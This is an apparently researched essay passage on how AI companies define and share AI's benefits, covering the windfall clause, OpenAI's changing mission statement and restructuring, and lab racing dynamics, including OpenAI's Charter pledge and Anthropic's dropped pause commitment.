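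Google DeepMind's best case for shared benefit is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The company published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and helped set up a free public database, which held over 200 million predicted structures by 2022. It was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3. It published the paper in May 2024 without code, and offered only a free website for non-commercial use with a daily limit. After scientists complained, it released the code that November and let academics apply for the weights. Both versions have helped researchers, so Google DeepMind can describe both as AI that benefits everyone, even though a small drug company could build only on AlphaFold 2.

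Meta's reading has changed more. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied. In July 2023 it let almost anyone download Llama 2, including businesses, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would spread AI's benefits more widely and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In July 2025 he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened.

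This is interpretive drift, since Meta kept the aim of broad sharing but went from treating open weights as the way to achieve it to treating them as one option among several. Zuckerberg did announce the change, and gave safety as the reason. Dennis and colleagues take that concern seriously, because wider access to powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best work to itself, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

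Open weights can also be less open than they seem. Downloading the model is free, but running a large one takes expensive computers. Dennis and colleagues therefore treat open weights as reducing the cost of access, not removing it. The weights do give people an independence that Cedar's users lack, since Meta can't switch off a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

Microsoft's mission is to "empower every person and every organization on the planet to achieve more", and it tends to share by providing infrastructure and training. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion digital program for Kenya, including an innovation lab in Nairobi for local entrepreneurs and organizations that develop AI services. Dennis and colleagues cite the program as an example of companies building skills in poorer countries. The $1 billion figure doesn't measure how many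 Kenyans have benefited. Microsoft also charges different prices for software in different countries. Dennis and colleagues point out that companies do this because it is profitable, but the lower prices are still useful to the people who pay them.

None of these companies specifies a baseline for comparison in the statements discussed here. On the other four questions, their answers look roughly like this:

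| Company | What it mainly shares | With whom | By when | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access, grants, and a planned fund with 5% of its shares | Users, nonprofits and "specific populations" it hasn't named | Access now; shares committed in October 2026, subject to approval | Anthropic, its founders and staff, and governments |
| Google DeepMind | Products and scientific tools | "Everyone", with limits on free and commercial use | Now, with no target date | Google DeepMind |
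| Meta | Model weights | Almost anyone who can run them | From July 2023, more selectively after July 2025 | Meta, while users pay the running costs |
| Microsoft | Software, infrastructure and training | "Every person and every organization" | No target date | Microsoft and partners such as G42 |
| OpenAI | Free and paid access, under a charter that promises "broadly distributed benefits" | Users in most countries | No target date | OpenAI |

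Every row includes some form of access, probably because access is the kind of sharing that fits best with selling a product. A free user may later pay, and an entrepreneur who learns on Microsoft's tools may keep using them. Only Anthropic's row includes a stake in the company, and no row includes a vote for the people who are supposed to benefit.

### The windfall clause

The best-known attempt to specify what a company would owe is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). A company that signs the clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The share rises in brackets, like an income tax, based on the company's profits as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

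| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). It owes $488.12 billion in total, a little under a tenth of its profit.

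Two outsiders with the same accounts and the same estimate of world output would get the same figure, so the clause is close to a decidable test. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to be easy to determine whether a signatory had paid. They also wanted companies always to gain from earning more, which the brackets ensure because no rate exceeds 50%. The 1% bracket makes a company start paying before the sums become huge, which shows whether the company means to keep its promise.

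O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing costs a company little when huge profits are unlikely. For a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the profits in the example, they put the expected cost at about $649 million in 2010 dollars. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same dollars. The $649 million estimate is somewhat too low, because they discounted future payments by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The usual method for a 10% rate is to divide by 1.1, which gives nearly $1 billion, still a small amount for a large technology company.

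The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to defend legally. American directors have to act in the corporation's interests, and courts judge a donation by what the directors could expect when they agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook granted Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had valued the company at about $100 million. The options later brought him over $5.3 billion, an absurd sum for a company of that size, but nobody could have foreseen it when they were granted. This argument weakens the longer a company waits to adopt the clause, because the expected cost rises with its chances of a windfall.

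The clause is less exact about which profits count. O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI, but their brackets use all of the company's profits, whether or not they come from AI. For a company like Google, which also makes money from advertising, the difference could be very large. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open who receives the money. They list qualities that the distributors should have, such as accountability and legitimacy, and say that the design of the distribution is at an early stage.

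The first of two objections that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss is that governments should tax windfall profits instead, so that elected representatives decide how to spend them. They agree that this might be better overall. But a willing company can adopt a clause without the political majority that a tax needs, and a clause can send money abroad more easily than most taxes do. They suggest that the clause could reduce what a company owes if its combined payments and taxes become too high. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle ground, and mentions the worry that taxes might not be enough if a few AI companies make monopoly profits.

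The second objection is that companies will find ways around the clause. A signatory might use accounting to move its profits to a company that hasn't signed. Careful contracts and monitoring would help, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the clause alone can stop a company determined to break its promise.

A third problem is that a precise promise can be a small one. If gross world product is $120 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. Cedar, with its $90 billion, could sign the clause and comply without giving anything away. If its profit rose to $1 trillion, it would owe $8.8 billion, less than $10 for each of its users. Anthropic's fund is vaguer about nearly everything except its initial size, yet it could give away tens of billions of dollars long before the clause required any payment. The clause is better for checking whether a company has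 kept its word, but someone who wants money to reach people soon might reasonably prefer the fund if they trust Anthropic's board.

### Sharing with whom, and why

Research on international benefit sharing starts from much the same complaint as the critics of the Asilomar principles. While the report by Dennis and colleagues was still in progress, Sam Manning, one of its lead authors, discussed it on a podcast, *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024). He said that companies and governments keep promising to distribute AI's benefits broadly, but that what this would mean remains "ambiguous or nebulous".

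Dennis and colleagues reduce the options to three. Companies and governments can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. They can share access to finished systems. Or they can share the proceeds, through cash payments, company shares or a global fund. Outsiders would do better to ask which of the three a company shares, and how much, than whether it shares the benefits.

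Price is one way to check whether a company shares access. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That was at least a fifth of the average annual income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income, where the average was $1,145 or less. A company could promise that its best model would never cost more than, say, 2% of the average income in any country, and anyone could test that promise. Dennis and colleagues found that no leading developer had yet adjusted its prices to local incomes. They thought doing so might be difficult because customers in rich countries could pretend to be elsewhere, and some developers were already losing money.

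Sharing resources poses a different problem, because one resource is often useless without the others. On the podcast, Frazier gave the example of sending a large amount of computing power to Uruguay and then wondering whether the engineers would turn up to use it. A company could truthfully report that it had shared thousands of chips even if almost nobody had benefited.

Motives for sharing also differ, and they affect who receives the benefits. A development agency would probably start with the poorest people, while a government that wants allies would start with countries useful to it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses offering states AI resources as an incentive to join a safety treaty. The incentive works only if states that refuse to join get less, which conflicts with benefiting as many people as possible. This might still be a good trade if the treaty prevented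 a catastrophe.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more suspicious of benefit-sharing. They consider both "sharing" and "benefits" contested terms, and warn that sharing can turn into dependency. A country that runs its hospitals on a free American or Chinese model benefits, but also gives a foreign company power over those hospitals. They point to poor precedents. Countries that handed over genetic material for research have usually not received a fair return, for example in pandemic medicines. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but poorer countries still lag far behind in using space technology.

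Wiaterek and Snoeij's criticism applies to Cedar even though Cedar gives its model away, because its users depend on a company they can't influence. The criticism applies less to open weights, which a country can keep and adapt. They ask which countries have enough bargaining power to demand better terms, and suggest India because it is a large market for American technology companies. They don't propose a finished alternative.

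Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to create them. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which a family of London barber-surgeons invented in the early 1600s. The family kept it secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies died in difficult births. Volvo did the opposite with the three-point seat belt in 1959, when it let other manufacturers use the patent free of charge.

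Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim gives a firmer answer to two of the five questions. The recipients are all people, and each must actually gain something, not just have the opportunity to. Cedar falls short of this standard, since about seven billion people don't use its model and two billion have no internet access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are less definite about who must provide the benefit, and say they can't offer a detailed plan for achieving it. They expect a mixture of open research, free services, public provision and international action. Several of the company readings above could contribute to it, but none would be enough alone.

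### Whether access does more good than money

Cedar's managers can reasonably reply that the free model is worth more to each user than an equal share of the profit. If Cedar divided its $90 billion profit among its 900 million users, each would get $100 a year, while a subscription to a comparable model might cost $240. Cedar can also provide the model every year without anyone having to set up a fund, choose recipients or prevent fraud.

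Some evidence supports this view. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that providing technology has advantages over giving money, since foreign aid often comes with conditions and distortions, and reforming institutions can take decades. They cite mobile phones in low-income countries, which helped people earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies. Dennis and colleagues add that market forces may spread AI quickly without special effort, because software is easier to distribute than machines. They also warn that taking chips and engineers away from leading developers could delay discoveries that would have helped everyone, including the intended recipients. That warning applies less to sharing profits, particularly those a company would otherwise pay to shareholders.

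The price of a subscription is a poor measure of its value to someone who would never have bought one. Someone who lives on $1,145 a year might well prefer $100 in cash, which is almost 9% of their income. Someone without a phone or electricity gets nothing from the free model. So free access is probably worth more than the cash to most people in rich countries, but less to many of the world's poorest people.

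It also depends on what happens to jobs. Anthropic's framework cites an economic model with a scenario in which output doubles while wages collapse. In that case Cedar's translator could have free access to the world's best AI model and still be unable to pay her rent, because every potential client would have it too. If most people keep their wages, wide access could easily do more good than any transfer a company is likely to make, but it can't replace lost income.

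## OpenAI's mission statement from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and US nonprofits must describe their mission or main activities on a public tax return each year. This makes OpenAI's wording easier to compare over time than that of most AI companies. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the descriptions from the returns for 2016 to 2024, and Gioino (2026) printed them in Fortune, in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison notes that the descriptions have some legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit should keep its tax exemption.

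### Six wordings in nine tax returns

In its first tax return, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The return also included statements about openness, money, safety and the distribution of benefits, which OpenAI later changed or removed at different times.

| Return for | Openness | Money | Safety | Distribution | Structure |
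|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | Nonprofit |
| 2018, 2019 | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Nonprofit, with a capped-profit subsidiary from March 2019 |
| 2020 | Absent | Kept | Kept | Kept | Capped-profit subsidiary |
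| 2021 | Absent | Kept | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Kept | Capped-profit subsidiary |
| 2022, 2023 | Absent | Kept | Kept, with the addition of AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Kept | Capped-profit subsidiary |
| 2024 | Absent | Removed | Removed | Removed | Capped-profit subsidiary, but a public benefit corporation by the time OpenAI filed |

OpenAI's mission statement in its tax return for 2024 retains only the aim "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

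Fortune's article prints six versions of the mission statement, which makes five changes, not the six in its headline. The word "safely" was only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although Gioino writes that it was in every earlier return. In the returns before 2022, OpenAI wrote of "safe AI technology".

The removal of "safely" got most of the attention, but the removal of "evenly" may matter more for shared benefit. If AGI made everyone on Earth $10 a year richer and made a few shareholders trillions, it would benefit all of humanity, but its benefits would clearly not be distributed as evenly as possible. The new sentence is stricter in other ways. "All of humanity" rules out an outcome that helps most people and harms the rest, which "humanity" alone arguably allowed. "Ensure" also covers AGI that another company builds, whereas the tax returns for 2021 to 2023 said OpenAI's mission was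 to build the technology itself.

OpenAI had already used the sentence in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, so for about six years it had two mission statements at once. The final edit did revise the tax return, as anyone can see by comparing the dated versions, but it brought the return into line with a mission that OpenAI had long stated elsewhere. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Sam Altman signed in November 2025, still mentions AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its list of accomplishments.

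An apparent edit to OpenAI's founding announcement is harder to classify. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence ends at "as possible" on OpenAI's own web page, which has the same date (OpenAI, 2015). Unless the press release and the web page differed from the start, someone removed "safely" without marking the change. An unannounced edit like that would fall between drift and revision.

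### From a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

In 2015, OpenAI was almost literally "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It had donors instead of investors. They had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world.

OpenAI dropped its promise of openness first. On an early mission page, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI said it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but expected eventually to withhold some technology for safety reasons. In the 2018 Charter, it added that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Its tax return for that year no longer mentioned sharing plans and capabilities. Because OpenAI had explained the change publicly, people who disliked it could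 at least dispute the reasons.

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, because it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. First-round investors put in just over $100 million and could receive up to 100 times that, or roughly $10 billion. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake.

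OpenAI still described itself as "unconstrained" in its tax returns for 2019 to 2023. It could defend the word, because on paper the mission outranked profit. But the word meant less than it had in 2015, when OpenAI had no investors to repay. After 2019 it had investors, though it could override their interests. This weakening is interpretive drift, and in 2020 it came close to breach. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) recalled that by 2020 it "needed to demonstrate that our technology could generate revenue" to raise more capital. A defender might reply that revenue is not a return to investors, and that the nonprofit, which filed the tax returns, had no such need.

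By late 2024 that defense was very weak, because investors had provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. Removing "unconstrained" from that year's tax return made the filing more accurate.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

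Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, saw the company's success and the mission as going together. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation's shares will be worth and the more the foundation can spend on philanthropy. Altman had explained the end of the profit cap in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published that May. He thought the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

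Whether the public gains from the exchange depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received the rest. The actual total isn't public, and this example ignores the nonprofit's small earlier stake and its right to extra shares.

| Total that OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
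|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new structure gives the foundation more than the old one would if OpenAI becomes one of the most successful companies in history without making the extraordinary profits that the cap was meant for, and far less if it does make them. Ending the cap was neither drift nor a revision of the mission, whose wording stayed the same, but it removed the closest thing OpenAI had to a test that could settle whether it shared its gains.

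In December 2026 the foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report. It has committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is about 0.6% of what it now owns.

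### Whether the goal stayed the same

In December 2024, OpenAI explained its 2019 rewording by saying that its "words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which is to benefit humanity. Gioino presents this as a comment on the latest changes, but OpenAI wrote it almost a year before it filed the shortened return.

A change of means to the same goal is a reasonable explanation for some of the changes. In the 2015 announcement, OpenAI valued its freedom from financial obligations because this would help it focus on "a positive human impact". It could sincerely conclude that it needed a different means once AI research became so expensive. The explanation works less well for "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", because that phrase described the result OpenAI wanted. And if the goal is only to benefit humanity, almost any change of wording could serve it.

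Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the shortened mission while reviewing the tax return. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, he argued that OpenAI had made profit a higher priority than safety. Neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety explicitly, so in his view it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. He also warned that a stock market listing would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders. OpenAI took a preliminary step toward a listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

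Delaware's attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, interprets the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's Charter also has a section on long-term safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests.

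However, this last condition makes the missing word "safely" more important. Two directors might disagree about whether to release a risky model that could speed up medical research. The first might argue that a dangerous model can't benefit all of humanity, and the second that patients who need better treatments would die because of a delay. Both are considering only the mission, and the mission statement doesn't settle which of them is right. If it still contained "safely", the second director would have a harder case to make, though the two could still disagree about how safe the model needs to be.

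Ebrahim is less convincing when he says that a 26% stake means the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That treats ownership as control, but the foundation's board appoints every director of the company, as he notes. He is more convincing when he points out that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

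### Data centers and universal prosperity

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Universal prosperity means that everyone should be able to have "an excellent life". To achieve this, Altman wants to give everyone easy-to-use AI with plenty of computing power, and expects people to use it to create value and make scientific discoveries. He also thinks that, for everyone to share fully in the prosperity, governments may need to consider new economic models, and companies need to build a huge amount of AI infrastructure and make it much cheaper.

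Altman then uses this principle to explain decisions that he admits look "weird", such as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and pushing to build data centers all over the world. He writes that a belief in universal prosperity drives these decisions.

The first part of the argument is plausible. In his May 2025 letter, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit how much they used. More data centers would ease that shortage. But cheaper computing spreads prosperity only if users get some of the savings, through lower prices or more free use, and Altman makes no promise about prices. A competitor interested only in profit would have much the same reasons to build, so the spending is weak evidence about whether OpenAI is serving its mission. Like Anthropic in its economic framework, Altman leaves much of the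 redistribution to governments.

In its Charter, OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" but promised in the same sentence to minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. In 2019 it wanted billions of dollars, mainly to develop AGI. In May 2025 Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. This is an example of interpretive drift, because the mission stayed the same while OpenAI went from seeing large sums as a necessary risk to citing its spending as a way of sharing AI's benefits.

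In the principles, Altman also warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and says he prefers one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) points out that OpenAI is itself one of the most powerful companies in the industry, and suggests that the principle could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. Altman may well still mean it. He writes that AI labs alone should not make the key decisions about AI, which would be a real limit on OpenAI, but he doesn't say which decisions these are or how anyone else would make them.

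Under the last principle, adaptability, Altman promises that OpenAI will be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Outsiders can check this commitment fairly easily. It would make future revisions visible, but it might not cover gradual changes in what OpenAI means by "prosperity".

### A personal AGI for everyone on Earth

Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the company's plan in more detail in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compare AI to electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. Electricity reached people unevenly at first, but daily life changed as access spread, and the larger benefits came from what people did with it. They want everyone to be able to use as much AI as they need.

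They list three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth with widely shared gains, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" that they can use however they choose.

This goal clearly answers only two of the five questions about sharing: what OpenAI will share (access) and with whom (everyone on Earth). Altman and Pachocki give no date, price or baseline, and they don't say who would pay for people who can't afford a subscription or have no internet connection.

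The goal also fits awkwardly with the Charter's definition of AGI. A personal AGI that met this definition would outperform its owner at most economically valuable work. The owner could end up like Cedar's translator, with an excellent assistant and too little paid work. The second goal partly addresses this, since everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity. But an opportunity that brought someone no benefit would not meet Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's standard, which requires an actual gain for each person.

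OpenAI gradually came to treat access as the main benefit. In 2019 it planned to share the profits above the cap. In December 2024 it said that after its first product in 2020 it had begun delivering the "benefits" part of the mission without waiting for AGI, and had learned to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". In May 2025, Altman called the ChatGPT service one of the most direct fulfillments of the mission he could imagine. In the tax return for 2024, OpenAI listed free access to o1-mini, one of its smaller models, among the nonprofit's accomplishments.

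This is the clearest drift in OpenAI's history, because the sentence about AGI has hardly changed since 2018, while the benefit it refers to has moved from a future technology to products that people already use. OpenAI did not hide the change, and the new reading has a precedent in 2015, when the founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", which is quite close to a personal AGI. But the founders planned to publish research and share patents, which others could have built on without OpenAI's permission. A personal AGI that runs in OpenAI's data centers would leave its users dependent on the company, like the users of Cedar's free model. Altman and Pachocki mention "open ecosystems", but they don't promise that people will be able to run their AGI themselves.

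### Which set of principles governs

Altman doesn't mention the Charter in "Our principles". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two texts as old and new versions, and noted that the new one omits the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI. But OpenAI never withdrew the Charter, which was still on its website in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

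OpenAI has relied on each text when it was useful. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) cited the Charter for its mission and the claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the five new principles guide its work. Outsiders still quote the Charter too. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) used the Charter's line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" to represent OpenAI's position.

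The Charter has a stronger formal claim than the 2026 principles to guide how OpenAI pursues its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use to execute the Mission." Delaware's attorney general secured a similar commitment. Neither agreement mentions the 2026 principles, which did not yet exist. The mission comes from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, a legal document that ranks above both sets of principles.

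However, the Charter has less legal force than it used to. In 2019 OpenAI said the subsidiary's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, put the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the company's adoption of the Charter, but explained that the promise to stop competing would be legally binding only if it were in the new company's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The Charter can lose legal force in this way while its wording and meaning stay the same, so this change is neither revision nor drift.

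Which text people apply matters in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Under the Charter, a critic can ask whether OpenAI did enough to minimize conflicts of interest. The 2026 principles don't mention conflicts of interest, so a critic using them would have to argue much less directly, perhaps from the principle about concentrated power.

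## Avoiding a race: a duty that depends on what rivals do

OpenAI can give away more of its income whatever its competitors do, but whether there is a race depends on their choices as well as its own.

Dan Weld, the computer scientist who had doubts about principle 19, made this objection to principle 18, on arms races in autonomous weapons. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Conn (2017) reported that Weld fervently hoped there would be no such race but was bothered that the principle "doesn't seem to have any operational form". An arms race arises from how several parties respond to one another, so he asked whose fault it would be. He expected each side to blame the other, deny that it was racing, and offer to stop if the other would "just relax". Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, agreed that people should avoid the race but thought it much harder to say whether they can.

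Principle 5 is somewhat better in this respect, since it tells "teams developing AI systems" to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. But a team can't cooperate by itself. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), Susan Craw said that success would "really depend on who's in this space with you", and that the principle would be hard to police. Elon Musk, who signed the principles, said that year that companies "kind of have to race", because otherwise a competitor would crush them.

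### Two labs that both oppose a race

Two invented labs, Dogwood and Elm, are each about to train a powerful model. Each can be careful, which means finishing its safety work first, or cut corners. Each number is how good an outcome is for a lab, counting everything the lab cares about, including the safety of the world.

| | Elm is careful | Elm cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Dogwood is careful** | 4 each | Dogwood 0, Elm 3 |
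| **Dogwood cuts corners** | Dogwood 3, Elm 0 | 2 each |

Each lab's best outcome is for both to be careful, which it prefers even to winning by cutting corners. But Dogwood has to choose without knowing what Elm will do. Let *p* be the chance that Elm cuts corners. If Dogwood is careful, its expected payoff is 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*. If it cuts corners, its expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Being careful is better only if 4 − 4*p* is greater than 3 − *p*, which is true when *p* is below one third.

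If Dogwood puts the chance that Elm will cut corners at 20%, it expects 3.2 from being careful and 2.8 from cutting corners, so it is careful. At 40% the figures are 2.4 and 2.6, so it cuts corners. If Elm has the same doubts about Dogwood, both labs race, which confirms each one's suspicion of the other. Each gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had, although both sincerely opposed a race.

The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety is "really just an act of selfishness", and that the only reason to do it is the belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to oneself. This isn't true of Dogwood, which would happily give up a win to have both labs be careful, and races only because it fears being the only careful one.

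A lab that simply wants to win would make the same public statements, though. Suppose a lab values winning by cutting corners at 5 instead of 3. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that name for the companies' situation. Game theorists call the version with a 3 a stag hunt, where good evidence that Elm is being careful is enough to make Dogwood careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, Dogwood would cut corners even if it were certain that Elm was being careful, so only a penalty or a binding agreement would stop it. Outsiders can't easily tell which game the AI companies are in, because the difference lies in what their leaders privately want.

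More rivals make a stag hunt harder. Suppose that one lab cutting corners is enough to leave a careful Dogwood with a payoff of 0, and that each rival independently has a 10% chance of doing so. With three rivals, the chance that at least one cuts corners is about 27%, and Dogwood is careful. With four, it is about 34%, just over the limit, so Dogwood races even though each rival is 90% likely to be careful. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in an essay, arguing that even if most companies are careful, a single one that isn't can endanger everyone.

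A lab in Dogwood's position might make a *conditional commitment*, which applies only if a stated condition is met, such as Elm also being careful. AI companies have written several of these, with quite different conditions.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It planned to work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

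OpenAI's promise addresses the fear behind a stag hunt. A careful lab in the lead has less reason to hurry if it knows its main rival will help it instead of overtaking it. The promise also requires a sacrifice, since OpenAI would have to give up the race when it might still win.

But the leading lab can rely on the promise only if it can predict several of OpenAI's judgments. OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safety-conscious and had the right values. It would also have to estimate the project's chances, probably without seeing the research, and two well-informed people could easily arrive at 45% and 55%. If OpenAI thought its own chances were just as good, it could say that nobody was about to build AGI "before we do". If two careful projects were equally close, the Charter doesn't specify which one OpenAI should assist. The promise suits a world with one clear leader better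 than the world of many strong AGI companies that Altman described in 2025.

Altman's April 2026 principles omit the promise, as Desmarais noted. The promise is still formally in force, like the rest of the Charter, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would be unwise to rely on it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first frontier safety framework from any company. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's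 description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels".

That description doesn't mention rivals, but a footnote in the policy did. Under the original version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

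Many readers thought otherwise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, acknowledged the misunderstanding in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. But he added that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting this impression.

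In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment altogether. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the same as Dogwood's fear of being careful alone. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it changed its policy because of what it expected its rivals to do.

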